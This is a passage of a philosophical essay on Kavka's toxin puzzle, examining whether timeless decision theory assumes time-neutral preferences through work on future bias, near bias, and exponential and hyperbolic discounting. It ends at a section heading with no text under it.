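Holton doubts that the condition is right in general. He describes Yuri, who loves Tonia when he is with Tonia and Lara when he is with Lara, and keeps abandoning each for the other. It would clearly be rational for him to stay with one of them. But he might be so contented by nature that he would regret neither choice, or so discontented that he would regret both, and in either case he fails the condition. So failing the condition doesn't always make it rational to give up a resolution. The example doesn't help the drinker much,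 however, because Yuri would gain from constancy in the years ahead, while she would gain nothing from drinking.

A resolute chooser might still regret breaking her word to herself. But if she regrets it because she thinks she ought to have drunk, her regret presupposes that she had a reason to drink, so it can't provide that reason.

### Drinking without an earlier resolution

Asked in the afternoon why you should drink, defenders of these views would give different answers.

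| View | Reason to drink in the afternoon |
|---|---|
| McClennen's resolute choice | You adopted a plan to drink, and people who carry out such plans do better than people who have to bind themselves |
| Gauthier's whole-plan argument | Drinking completes a plan that has left you better off than having no plan |
| Promise to yourself | You are obliged to do what you promised |
| TDT | The output you are now computing also determines what you forecast at midnight, and so whether you were paid |

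Only the last reason doesn't refer to an earlier resolution. Yudkowsky agrees with McClennen that a resolute chooser does better than a sophisticated one, because the resolute chooser doesn't pay to bind herself. But he thinks it "better still to have no need of resoluteness". A follower of TDT forms an intention at midnight, but honoring it isn't her reason for drinking.

This difference affects whether you should drink in some variants of the puzzle. Suppose you talked yourself into the intention overnight, by a process that did not depend on what you would decide the next day, and the money arrived. Gauthier would say you should drink, because you made a commitment and have gained from it. Under TDT you should refuse, because the payment did not depend on the output you are now computing.

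Suppose the billionaire pays you while you sleep if he predicts that you would drink the toxin after waking to find the money and a letter of explanation. You never adopted a plan to drink, so Gauthier's argument for carrying out plans doesn't give you a reason to do so. A follower of TDT would drink if she treats the payment as depending on the output of her decision procedure.

McClennen's view is harder to apply to the second variant. He considers people who never made a resolution but can ask what they would have resolved had they thought about it earlier. If that question can settle what you should do, resolute choice comes close to UDT and, like UDT, needs no actual resolution. In its usual form, resolute choice requires you to have made a resolution and to remember it. Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, argues that McClennen's idea of commitment presupposes more basic capacities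 for evaluation and memory. On this version, if you accidentally forgot your resolution overnight, you would have no plan to carry out, but a follower of TDT who still knew the terms of the offer could work out the answer again.

A follower of TDT can also reply to Parfit that drinking is not a mere side effect of her intention, because she could not have formed the intention if her afternoon computation had output "refuse". Parfit could answer, as a causal decision theorist would, that a purely logical dependence gives her no reason to drink. Gauthier's argument doesn't rely on this dependence, but it requires you to complete a plan that has already given you everything you wanted from it.

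## Time-neutral preferences and the claim that the theory assumes them

By the afternoon, the payment is in the past and the illness is in the future. If you care little about the past, you may seem to have nothing to weigh against the illness, whichever decision theory you follow. This may be why McCluskey wrote that TDT assumes time-neutrality.

### Caring about when things happen

If you are time-neutral and must spend an equally painful hour at the dentist either this week or next year, you have no preference between the two, though most people would.

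Near bias means caring less about future events the further off they are. Timmerman's *Review of Time Biases* (2020) gives the example of people who would choose a three-hour colonoscopy in eighteen months over a two-hour one today.

Future bias means caring less about past events than about future ones. The standard example comes from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. You wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday without anesthetic, or you will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the long operation, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain. Someone with absolute future bias gives past pain no weight, so she would feel the same relief however long the operation had lasted.

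Both biases concern timing itself, not things that come with it. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* illustrates this with Annie, a labradoodle who would rather eat her liver cake now than later. If her only reason is that the cake will go stale, or that someone else may eat it, she isn't time-biased. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, similarly asks people who think they prefer to wait for good things whether they would pay $5 to receive a wonderful gift in five years instead of this month. Sullivan wouldn't, and she suspects that people who like waiting are really enjoying the anticipation.

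### Ten meals in the past or one in the future

Sullivan claims that people give no weight to pleasures and pains once they are over. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, tested this with an online survey. They recruited 522 people in the United States and analyzed the answers of the 302 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check.

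Participants read about an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage on a ship that normally serves bland food. On one schedule, the ship serves the astronaut's favorite meal only once, tomorrow. On the other, it has already served that meal ten times, most recently yesterday. The astronaut wakes from a dream and briefly can't remember which schedule the ship is following. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would prefer to learn the ship was on one schedule rather than the other.

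The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. The meal was either the astronaut's favorite or the one they most disliked, and the astronaut was either the participant or a man called Freddie. In each version, half the participants rated the opposite statement, in case people tend to agree with whatever they read. A future-biased answer meant preferring one favorite meal tomorrow to ten in the past, or ten disliked meals in the past to one tomorrow.

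| Version | Future-biased | Opposite preference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your own disliked meals (88 people) | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's disliked meals (70 people) | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Your own favorite meals (70 people) | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's favorite meals (74 people) | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

Most people would rather have had ten bad meals than have one still to come, but they wouldn't give up ten good meals in the past for one in the future. Greene and colleagues had predicted that participants would be future-biased about both good and bad meals for themselves, and about neither for Freddie. Instead, participants' preferences depended on whether the meals were good or bad, regardless of whose they were. The researchers conclude that people give past pleasures some weight, contrary to Sullivan's claim.

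Memory may explain part of this, because ten good dinners leave you with something pleasant to remember. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025), adults compared ten painful events in the past with one in the future. Most preferred the ten past events if they would never remember them, but there was no clear preference if their memories were about to return. In *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) asked about everyday pains and pleasures in scenarios without amnesia. Adults preferred pain in the past and pleasure in the future when the amounts were equal, but they typically dropped this preference as soon as the past amount was larger.

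None of these studies included a choice like the one in the toxin puzzle, where the benefit is in the past and the harm is in the future. Money is also not a pleasure in itself. Still, the results make it unlikely that most people would give no weight to a million dollars just because they had received it that morning.

### Sullivan's case against near bias

Sullivan's *Time Biases* (2018) is about prudential rationality, which concerns what you should prefer for your own sake. It relies on two main principles. According to the Success Principle, a rational person always prefers that the rest of her life go as well as possible. According to the Non-Arbitrariness Principle, a prudentially rational person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give her no reason to prefer one thing to another.

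Her argument from the Success Principle runs as follows.

1. A rational person always prefers that the rest of her life go as well as possible.
2. A near-biased person sometimes chooses a smaller good now over a greater good in the distant future.
3. The rest of her life would go better if she chose the greater good.
4. So near bias is irrational in such choices.

Her argument from the Non-Arbitrariness Principle is similar.

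1. A prudentially rational person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences.
2. How far an event is from the present is an arbitrary difference.
3. A near-biased person's preferences respond to it.
4. So near bias is irrational.

You could defend near bias by saying that people change, so whoever enjoys the later good will be less fully you. Parfit made a view of this kind famous. Sullivan's example is a choice between spending $100 on dinner tomorrow and saving it towards a jet ski in 34 years, whose owner may have little in common with you psychologically. She replies that a later person either is you or isn't. She also describes Jonathan, a stressed and extroverted lawyer who becomes quiet and peaceful at a meditation retreat. She thinks this change doesn't reduce his reason beforehand to care how he will fare there.

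Tim Campbell's 2019 review of the book casts doubt on this example. Jonathan may always have had a quiet side that only a retreat brings out, in which case the retreat doesn't change him much. If it does make him lose all his present goals, caring less about the person he will become no longer seems so irrational.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, questions the Non-Arbitrariness Principle. On a view that goes back to David Hume, people don't need reasons for their basic preferences, so a preference can't be irrational merely because nothing supports it. Sullivan presents the principle as an elementary requirement of consistency and coherence. Podgorski disagrees, because someone can prefer apples to oranges for no reason without being inconsistent, unlike someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples.

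Hume's view has its own problem, which Podgorski illustrates with a character called Garfield. Garfield hates being in pain on Mondays so much that he would choose an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday over one with anesthetic on a Monday. If nobody needs reasons for basic preferences, it is hard to explain what is wrong with Garfield's preference.

Podgorski also doubts that an appeal to self-interest can replace the principle, because you can care about your own welfare and, separately, about when things happen to you. Sullivan could reply that caring about timing is still *prudentially* irrational. But she would then have to show that no other part of rationality permits it, in the way that rationality permits an artist to care about making something beautiful even if doing so leaves her somewhat worse off.

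### Her case against future bias

Many philosophers reject near bias but see nothing wrong with future bias. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) call this combination untenable and conclude that anyone who rejects near bias should be neutral about the past as well.

In her book, Sullivan argues against absolute future bias with a principle she calls Weak Forecasting. If you have, and always will have, all the relevant information about your options, the principle permits you to choose one that you are sure never to regret over one that you foresee regretting at some point. Campbell illustrates the argument with a choice between 10 units of pleasure now and 1 unit later. Suppose you give the past no weight. If you take the 10, you will regret it as soon as they are over, because you could still have had 1 to look forward to. If you take the 1, you will never regret it, because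 at every later time the 10 would have been in the past anyway. Weak Forecasting therefore permits you to choose 1 unit over 10, which seems crazy, and Sullivan blames this result on the future bias.

Timmerman suspects that Weak Forecasting is at fault. Suppose one option brings eleven units of good and one unit of pain, and you would briefly regret choosing it while the pain lasted. Another option brings five units of good, no pain and no regret. Weak Forecasting permits you to choose the second option, although it is clearly worse for you. This example doesn't depend on discounting the past. Sullivan could rule out that choice with the Success Principle, but Timmerman thinks her argument would then depend entirely on that principle.

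The argument also applies only to people whose future bias is absolute or nearly so. If you gave past pleasures a fifth of the weight of future ones, the 10 units would still count as 2 once they were over, and you wouldn't regret choosing them. Most participants in the meal experiment preferred having eaten ten favorite meals in the past to eating one in the future, so the argument doesn't apply to their attitude to pleasure, though it may apply to their attitude to pain.

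Sullivan argues separately that whether an event is past or future is as arbitrary a basis for preference as how far off it is. She explains both near bias and future bias by evolution. Our ancestors did better if they reacted most strongly to things they could control, and they had more control over the near future than the distant future, and none over the past. Campbell sees a major advantage in this explanation, which is that it would explain why people are future-biased about their own lives but neutral about other people's. Greene and colleagues' results weaken this point, because their participants were just as keen for Freddie's disliked meals to be in the past as they were for their own. Greene and colleagues suggest a different argument for neutrality. People discount past pains much more than past pleasures, and unless someone can explain why they should, future bias may be arbitrary.

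Other evidence suggests that people distrust some of their own biases. In *A Wrinkle in Time*, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) found that people wanted more compensation for future work than for identical past work when different people judged each. The difference disappeared when the same people judged both, and the researchers inferred that people consider it irrational. But this doesn't seem to apply to unpleasant experiences, because participants in the meal experiment compared past and future directly and still preferred to have ten bad meals in their past.

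Campbell mainly objects that Sullivan's two principles conflict. In Parfit's hospital case, under the Success Principle, you should hope that you had the ten-hour operation yesterday, because the rest of your life would then contain no surgery. But if the difference between past and future is arbitrary, under the Non-Arbitrariness Principle you should hope for the one-hour operation, because it means less pain overall. Campbell suggests changing the Success Principle so that a rational person prefers that her life *as a whole* go as well as possible.

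### What McCluskey claims

Reading the book persuaded McCluskey that preferences about the past mean something. He also finds it suspicious to discount the past, unless you discount it by the same rules as the future. In one of Sullivan's examples, people who sue over an accident ask for more money while they are in pain than after it ends. No single example convinced McCluskey, but he thought that together they showed a real pattern.

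But he doesn't find it helpful to frame these problems in terms of preferences about the past. He thinks TDT seems to provide "a more natural and comprehensive solution". He adds that the theory "assumes time-neutrality", or at least a discount rate "low enough to approximate time-neutrality" while the problem lasts.

McCluskey doesn't show how TDT would solve these problems. TDT doesn't help Parfit's patient, who has nothing to decide and can only wait for the nurse. It might help with the lawsuit if the person suing thinks of her two claims as outputs of nearly the same computation and so asks for the same amount each time.

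McCluskey offers two tests for telling a reasonable concern for the past from the sunk cost fallacy, which is sticking with something only because of what you have already put into it. You can ask whether you have learned anything that would have changed your earlier decision, or what an impartial observer would say. By the first test, you should drink the toxin, because when you formed the intention you already expected the money to be there.

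### His charge against Sullivan

McCluskey reads Sullivan as doubting that drinking the toxin is rational. He finds this doubt hard to reconcile with her view that decisions shouldn't depend on what time it is, as long as the rest of your evidence is the same. He concludes that her position looks time-biased, but admits he hasn't identified which of her premises leads to it.

The Success Principle seems biased toward the future. In the afternoon, the rest of your life will go better if you don't drink, and under the principle, nothing that happened earlier counts.

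However, Campbell's version of the principle would not lead you to drink either. If you treat the money as settled, your life as a whole contains the million whether or not you drink, and it contains a day's illness only if you do. A time-neutral follower of CDT would therefore refuse. Thinking that it is irrational to drink may only mean that you don't think the payment depends on your choice in any way that matters, so it isn't a sign of time bias. In Kavka's version, your evidence changes between the two times anyway, because you learn overnight whether you were paid.

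Sullivan's view of plans could also explain her doubts. According to Campbell, she sometimes allows people to honor past costs to follow through on a plan they rationally adopted, but not by choosing options they have forsworn or will regret. Someone lying ill, with the million already in her account, might well regret having drunk the toxin.

### McCluskey's own discount rate

McCluskey isn't strictly time-neutral. He thinks of the person he was ten years ago, or will be in ten years, as perhaps 75% him, and he cares about that person accordingly. He thinks Sullivan was too quick to give up on measuring how closely a person's present and future selves are connected. He thinks you may care about your future self for reasons similar to those that make you feel connected to your friends, including how much you expect to interact.

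McCluskey also thinks that strict neutrality has odd results over very long periods. If you are neutral and care only about your total well-being, you should prefer a long enough life that is barely worth living to a short and very happy one. Sullivan is uncomfortable with this conclusion. McCluskey guesses that she finds it repugnant because she intuitively cares less about distant future selves. He avoids the conclusion by openly discounting them.

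This is why his claim about TDT includes the words "low enough". A weight of 75% after ten years is a discount rate of a little under 3% a year, which would reduce the value of a million dollars by less than $80 over one day. McCluskey can therefore discount his future and still count himself among those whose preferences suit the theory, at least for a problem as short as Kavka's.

### A reconstruction of the missing argument

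McCluskey asserts without argument that TDT assumes near-neutrality. The following reconstruction is one way to support the claim, though he might not accept it.

1. When you have to decide whether to drink, the payment is in the past and only the illness lies ahead.
2. A follower of TDT will drink only if the payment still counts in her calculation.
3. It counts for enough only if she gives past benefits nearly the same weight as future ones.
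4. So TDT leads people to drink only if they are time-neutral or close to it.

The argument fits McCluskey's view that any discounting should follow the same rules for the past and the future. A low discount rate would then leave a payment from a few hours ago with nearly its full weight. But the argument is about future bias, whereas "discount rate" usually refers to how much less you care about the distant future. If you have a low discount rate for the future but give the past no weight, the payment will no longer matter to you by the afternoon.

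Step 1 is true of the payment but not of the things you will buy with it. Step 2 follows from the TDT calculation, because without the reward, only the illness counts toward the value of drinking. Step 3 is the most doubtful, because a million dollars outweighs a day's illness by so much that you could discount the money heavily and still want to drink.

A follower of TDT may also have less reason than other people to discount the payment. One explanation of future bias is that people stop caring about the past because they can't affect it. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* describes a 2020 study in which people were less future-biased when they imagined being able to affect the past, although much of the bias remained. A follower of TDT thinks the payment depends on what she decides, even though she doesn't think she can change the past. If this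 dependence has the same effect on people as causal influence, following TDT might weaken her future bias. The study doesn't show this, because its participants imagined causal influence.

### Preferences as an input to the theory

The usual reply to a claim like McCluskey's is that a decision theory takes your preferences as given. TDT specifies which probabilities to use but leaves the utilities up to you. Since a description of an outcome can include when each event happens, your utilities can favor a payment this year over the same payment next year, or give no weight to yesterday's pain. CDT and EDT also leave utilities open, so a follower of TDT is as free to discount as a follower of either. If McCluskey means that time-neutrality is part of TDT, he is mistaken.

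Yudkowsky does reject discounting, which may make the two ideas seem connected. In 2008, before he published TDT, he argued that people should not care less about events simply because they are further in the future. He accepted adjustments for inflation, other investments, and the chance of an intervening catastrophe, but he couldn't see why clean water for a poor family in 2008 should matter 5% more than clean water for a similar family in 2009. At that rate, it would be worth saving one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result. He added that any discount curve other than an exponential one would make your preferences conflict with those of your future selves.

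Yudkowsky's view of discounting is about what is worth caring about, and his examples mostly concern other people's welfare. The toxin puzzle is about one person's money and illness, and a person can be time-neutral about other people's welfare without being time-neutral about their own. *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests similarly that time-neutrality should govern impersonal judgments of social welfare but need not apply to individuals' decisions about their own lives. You can also accept TDT and reject Yudkowsky's view of discounting, or be completely time-neutral and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

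McCluskey may have meant only that TDT won't lead you to drink unless your preferences are nearly time-neutral. The reply doesn't refute this weaker claim, because TDT's recommendations depend on your preferences. Future bias also creates a difficulty that is easy to miss in TDT's formula, which contains a single set of utilities even though a future-biased person's preferences change overnight. At midnight she gives the million its full weight because it is still to come, and by the next afternoon she gives it less.

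## Consistent choice without equal concern for all times

A future-biased person's preferences change overnight, so TDT may need preferences that stay the same from midnight to the afternoon. This is a different requirement from caring equally about all times, and the word "timeless" makes the two easy to confuse. It can suggest any of these ideas:

- Time-invariance is a feature of a problem. A dilemma is time-invariant if the outcome of a fixed act at a fixed time doesn't depend on when you decided on it.
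- Dynamic consistency is a feature of a person's choices. You are dynamically consistent if, when the time to act comes, you still prefer what you earlier preferred to do then.
- Time-neutrality is a feature of what a person cares about, namely equal concern for all times.

### What Yudkowsky's argument requires

Yudkowsky wants a way of deciding that gives the same answer at any time, so that nobody has to pay to commit herself in advance. One of his examples comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

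A person with these preferences can lose money in the following game. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05 a switch determines the prize. Position Y pays $2,400, and position X pays $2,500 with a probability of 33/34. The switch starts at Y. Before noon she compares a 34% chance of $2,400 with a 33% chance of $2,500, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the game continues after noon, she compares a certain $2,400 with a slightly risky $2,500, so she pays another penny to move it back. She could be time-neutral and still lose both pennies, because her preferences reverse for a reason unrelated to the delay before the prizes.

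A follower of CDT can reply that her preferences never reverse in Newcomb's problem, and that she would bind herself there only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky introduces time-invariance to answer this reply. Newcomb's predictor is equally accurate about people who committed themselves last week and people who decide in front of the boxes. Yudkowsky argues that if both kinds of one-boxer receive the same amount, needing to commit early is a sign of dynamic inconsistency.

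She can still object that an early decision causes the predictor to fill the box and a late one doesn't. In Newcomb's Soda, a follower of EDT would commit to vanilla before drinking the soda but choose chocolate afterward. She could similarly object that only the later choice is evidence about which soda she drank. Yudkowsky dismisses both objections, arguing that decisions are for the sake of outcomes, and the outcomes are the same. He admits that this comes close to assuming what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

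Kavka's puzzle is not time-invariant as it stands. If you decide before midnight to drink, you get the million, but if you first decide to drink the next afternoon, you get ill for nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can criticize a person for wanting to commit early in such a problem. The puzzle becomes time-invariant only if your midnight forecast reflects the decision you will make in the afternoon.

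Dynamic consistency concerns a person's choices at different times. Yudkowsky extends the idea to decision procedures, calling a person reflectively inconsistent if she wishes she had a different procedure. Everyone who is dynamically inconsistent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes her later self would decide differently. But someone can be reflectively inconsistent without reversing any preference. Suppose a follower of CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow and can rewrite her procedure tonight. By her causal standard, she should add an exception that makes her one-box. She would refuse only if she valued her way of reasoning more than any prize.

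The philosopher James Joyce defends a two-boxer, Rachel, who admits that she would like to be the type of person who leaves the $1,000 behind, as Irene does. Joyce says that Rachel envies Irene's options but does not endorse her choice. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel does not want Irene's genes or background, only to belong to the class of people who one-box.

To show that a person could avoid such wishes, he imagines an agent called Gloria. On any decision-determined problem, Gloria works out what people who make each decision receive, then makes the decision with the highest expected utility. She doesn't need to commit in advance, so she does well even if she first hears of the problem after the predictor has moved. Gloria keeps the same utility function throughout the argument, but that function could favor a payment this year over the same payment next year. The argument therefore requires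 stable preferences, which need not be time-neutral.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting combines stable preferences with unequal concern. It reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for every year of delay. Hyperbolic discounting reduces it steeply over the first few years and more gently after that. For a reward worth A that arrives after t years, the present value V is

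- exponential: V = A / (1 + r)ᵗ
- hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + k × t)

where r and k measure how impatient the person is.

In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, Ainslie (2007) reports that hundreds of people have told him they would choose $100 now over $200 in three years, but $200 in nine years over $100 in six. The table shows what these rewards are worth today to an exponential discounter with r = 0.3 and a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1.

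| Reward | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| $200 in 3 years | 91.0 | 50.0 |
| $100 in 6 years | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| $200 in 9 years | 18.9 | 20.0 |

The exponential discounter prefers the $100 in both pairs. Adding six years to both delays divides both values by the same number, so their order stays the same. The hyperbolic discounter prefers $100 now but would wait for the $200 when both rewards are far off. Suppose she asks for the $200 in nine years. Six years later, she could have $100 immediately or $200 after three more years. If she still discounts the same way, she will want the $100, although she has learned nothing new. Ainslie reports that hyperbolic curves fit the choices of people and animals better than exponential ones do.

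In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep confirming it. As *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender, 2023) explains, Strotz's answer was that only an exponential discount function guarantees this. Not discounting at all qualifies, because it is exponential discounting at a rate of zero. A rate of 30% a year also qualifies, so you don't need a low rate to be dynamically consistent about future rewards.

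Strotz's result concerns plans for the future. To keep the same preferences once events are over, an exponential discounter would have to give past events more weight the longer ago they happened. At a discount rate of 30% a year, a pleasure from a year ago would have to count 1.3 times as much as one today. Podgorski discusses a rare defense of such a bias toward the earlier by Bradley Saad, who argues that past events still exist and that a good event is worth more the longer it will have existed. Podgorski replies that having ended long ago doesn't add to the pleasure an event contains.

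McCluskey's idea of discounting the past by the same rules as the future creates a different problem, because preferences then change over time. If an event's weight falls with its distance from the present in both directions, Monday's dinner counts for more than Friday's on Monday, but for less by Friday. This happens even if the discounting is exponential in both directions. At McCluskey's own rate of under 3% a year, though, the shift over a single day is tiny. His phrase "low enough" therefore has a clear purpose, since a low rate keeps this kind of discounting close to consistent for as long as the toxin puzzle lasts.

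### Callender and Greene on neutrality

The hyperbolic discounter's answers in the table do not yet amount to a reversal, because she gives them all on the same day. If she says she will wait for the $200 and then does wait, nobody can exploit her. To show what is missing, Callender distinguishes three conditions:

- Stationarity: on any one day, your preference between two rewards depends on their sizes and the gap between them, and stays the same if both are further off.
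- Consistency: your preference between two rewards with fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.
- Invariance: your preference stays the same if the rewards and the day on which you choose all move by the same amount.

Any two of these conditions imply the third. The hyperbolic discounter violates Stationarity, but she will reverse her preference only if she also discounts in the same way six years later, as Invariance requires. When researchers tested the same people twice, a substantial number violated Invariance.

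Economists usually defend exponential discounting by appealing to Stationarity, which Callender doesn't find compelling in itself. He derives it from a form of temporal neutrality:

1. Whether an event is past, present or future should make no difference to your preferences.
2. If it makes no difference, your preferences satisfy Consistency.
3. The calendar date of an event should make no difference to your preferences either.
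4. If it makes no difference, they satisfy Invariance.
5. Consistency and Invariance together imply Stationarity.
6. Given the usual axioms about preferences, Stationarity implies exponential discounting.
7. So a temporally neutral person discounts exponentially.

Callender admits that critics can question both forms of neutrality. Tastes change, and someone who once preferred chocolate ice cream to coffee isn't irrational for preferring coffee now. Dates can matter too. You might want champagne on your birthday but not the day after, although the reason may be the birthday rather than the date.

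The argument does not determine the discount rate. Callender would need a stricter principle to reach a rate of zero, one under which the delivery times of rewards do not matter at all. He doesn't adopt it, because economists assume that the future would far outweigh the present without some discounting.

In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene objects to a similar argument in an earlier article by Callender. Philosophers who defended neutrality, such as Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, opposed all discounting for time itself. Greene says that using their arguments to support a constant discount rate is like quoting an anarchist, who thinks all taxation is theft, to support a flat tax.

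Greene illustrates the disagreement with a choice of cookies. Suppose you choose one cookie today over two tomorrow, mainly because it comes sooner, but would choose two cookies in eight days over one in seven. An economist who accepts only exponential discounting objects to the combination. Greene objects to the first choice by itself, because you accept less pleasure for an arbitrary reason. If discounting were permissible and different people could have different rates, Greene sees no reason why one person's rate should have to stay the same. A steep exponential discounter is also no more prudent than a hyperbolic one. If both are too lazy to exercise early in the morning, the hyperbolic discounter sets an alarm and ignores it, while the exponential discounter never sets one.

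In the earlier article, Callender also argued that nobody prefers a reward purely because it comes sooner, since age and uncertainty always influence the preference too. Greene answers that a bad reason is still bad when combined with good ones. If it is irrational to choose a fish and chip shop because it may give you food poisoning, it is still irrational to count that risk in the shop's favor when the shop is also cheap.

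The tax analogy has less force against the 2023 paper, where Callender makes clear that his premises do not lead to a discount rate of zero. The remaining disagreement is partly about which view should be called neutrality, and TDT doesn't depend on the answer. If TDT requires only stable preferences about the future, any constant discount rate is sufficient, and McCluskey's condition that the rate be near zero is stricter than necessary.

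### How future bias reverses a preference

A person who doesn't discount the future can still reverse her preferences if she is future-biased. For example, a patient might face either a painful ten-hour operation tomorrow or a painful one-hour operation in three days, and either way a drug will erase her memory of it. She would pay a dollar to have the shorter operation.

Two days later, like Parfit's hospital patient, she wakes up with no memory of an operation and hopes she had the long one yesterday rather than facing the short one tomorrow. She would now pay a dollar for that to be true. Her preference has reversed, although she still doesn't know which operation is hers.

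Now suppose that perfect predictors assign the operations, and give the ten-hour operation only to patients who will be future-biased when they wake. This patient suffered for ten hours yesterday, while a time-neutral patient would have suffered for one hour. The patient's preference would reverse even without the predictors, but with them, patients whose preferences will reverse suffer nine more hours of pain. In ordinary life, hoping that a pain is already over doesn't lead to more pain.

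Tarsney (2017), in *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, describes a similar case in which someone must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future. He concludes that future bias can affect which actions are rational, as well as which attitudes are. He also thinks the case undermines defenses of the bias as a useful rule of thumb for creatures who can influence only the future.

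TDT would not protect the patient from her future bias. Suppose the predictors go by which operation she would pick if someone asked her on waking. If her computation returns "the long one", she had ten hours of pain yesterday, which she now cares little about. If it returns "the short one", she has an hour of pain ahead of her. On waking, she prefers the long one. A follower of CDT would think her answer made no difference to which operation she had, but a follower of TDT would think it did, so her future bias would give her a reason to pick the ten hours.

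Two days earlier she would have wanted her waking self to choose differently, so she is reflectively inconsistent in Yudkowsky's sense. If you accept his standard for problems like this, you have a reason to reject future bias, and to reject hyperbolic discounting where it leads to similar reversals. This supports part of McCluskey's claim, but the standard doesn't give you a reason to reject a constant discount rate on future benefits.

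### Bargaining between successive selves

If your successive selves want different things, perhaps they could cooperate. TDT tells people who run the same computation to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and Ainslie thinks willpower works through a related bargain. Each day's self would like to give in to temptation today and have all the later selves resist, but would rather every self resisted than every self gave in.

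*Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a summary of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, mentions an alcoholic who moves to a town where nobody sells alcohol. Most people can't arrange their lives like that and have to rely on resolutions. According to Ainslie, a resolution works because you treat today's choice as a test case. If you give in today, you expect to give in tomorrow, and you lose much of what you hoped to gain by resisting.

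The explanation has two parts, and the evidence is better for the claim that people become more patient when they choose for a whole series at once. Suppose that every week you can have a reward worth 5 immediately or one worth 9 a week later, and that you discount hyperbolically with k = 1 per week. By itself, the 9 is worth 9/2 = 4.5 today, so you take the 5. If you choose for five weeks together, the totals are

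- smaller rewards: 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 11.4
- larger rewards: 9 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 13.05

and you would rather wait every time. Choosing for the whole series makes no difference to an exponential discounter who also values the 9 at 4.5. For her, the larger rewards are worth nine-tenths as much as the smaller ones, however many she adds up.

Experiments support this prediction. Ainslie describes a study in which students chose larger, later sums of money more often when they had to decide for five weeks at once than when they decided each week. The effect was stronger when the reward was pizza. Rats also waited more often when one choice determined the outcome of three trials.

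Ainslie has less evidence that people treat single choices as test cases. He relies partly on a thought experiment by John Monterosso about a smoker who is trying to quit. An angel tells her she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Lecture audiences agree that she has no incentive to refuse today's cigarette. They say the same if the angel instead tells her she will never smoke again after today. Refusing seems worthwhile only while her future smoking is in doubt, so Ainslie concludes that today's choice matters as a precedent.

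A follower of CDT can accept this explanation, because what you do today affects what you later expect of yourself. TDT could produce cooperation even without that effect, as it does in Pittard's repeated offer when someone erases your memory after every toss. But you would still discount hyperbolically, and a single choice between $100 and $200 is not part of a series. When the $100 becomes available, TDT gives you no reason to turn it down to satisfy a preference you had six years earlier.

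An agent who discounts exponentially can still be at odds with her past self. Some critics of TDT attribute weakness of will to hyperbolic discounting, and think CDT with exponential discounting would cure it without a new decision theory. Exponential discounting would stop reversals about future rewards. But suppose an agent gives tomorrow's benefits half the weight of today's, and each day she can give up 6 to receive 10 the next day. The 10 is worth only 5 to her now, so she declines. The next day she will wish she had accepted, unless she gives yesterday's cost nearly twice the weight of today's benefit. She then declines that day's offer too.

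Other inconsistencies arise without discounting. The online reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives counterfactual mugging as an example. A follower of CDT would commit to paying the $100 before the predictor copied her for his simulation, but not afterward. A follower of EDT would commit at any time before she learned how the coin had landed. In the discussion thread *realworld newcomblike problems*, one contributor makes a related point about costly punishments. Reputation gives followers of CDT a reason to carry them out, but the contributor thinks these cases also have an acausal core, which Newcomb's problem isolates.

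Exponential discounting would not remove the inconsistency in the toxin puzzle either, because a follower of CDT would want to commit herself in advance to drinking even if she didn't discount at all.

### What a single toxin offer leaves to bargain with

Ainslie lists Kavka's puzzle among the thought experiments that challenge common assumptions about the will. On his account of willpower, the reason to drink would be the precedent it sets. If no later resolution depends on this one, you lose that reason, just as the smoker loses her reason to refuse a cigarette once the angel tells her that she will keep smoking in the future whatever she does now.

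Your midnight self wants your afternoon self to drink, but once the money is in the bank, your midnight self can't reward your afternoon self for drinking or punish it for refusing. No future self will reward it for drinking either.

The two selves also differ from identical players in a prisoner's dilemma, who face the same choice, so if one cooperates, the other does too. In the toxin puzzle, one self forms an intention and the other has to drink. TDT connects them only through the midnight forecast, and your afternoon self gains nothing from being someone who drinks except the million she already has.

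## How attitudes to time change the decision to drink

By the afternoon, only a reward you already have can outweigh the illness. McCluskey's claim suggests that you will drink only if that reward still matters to you nearly as much as it did the evening before. He gives no figures, so the calculation below is a new test of his claim.

### Weighing the reward against the illness

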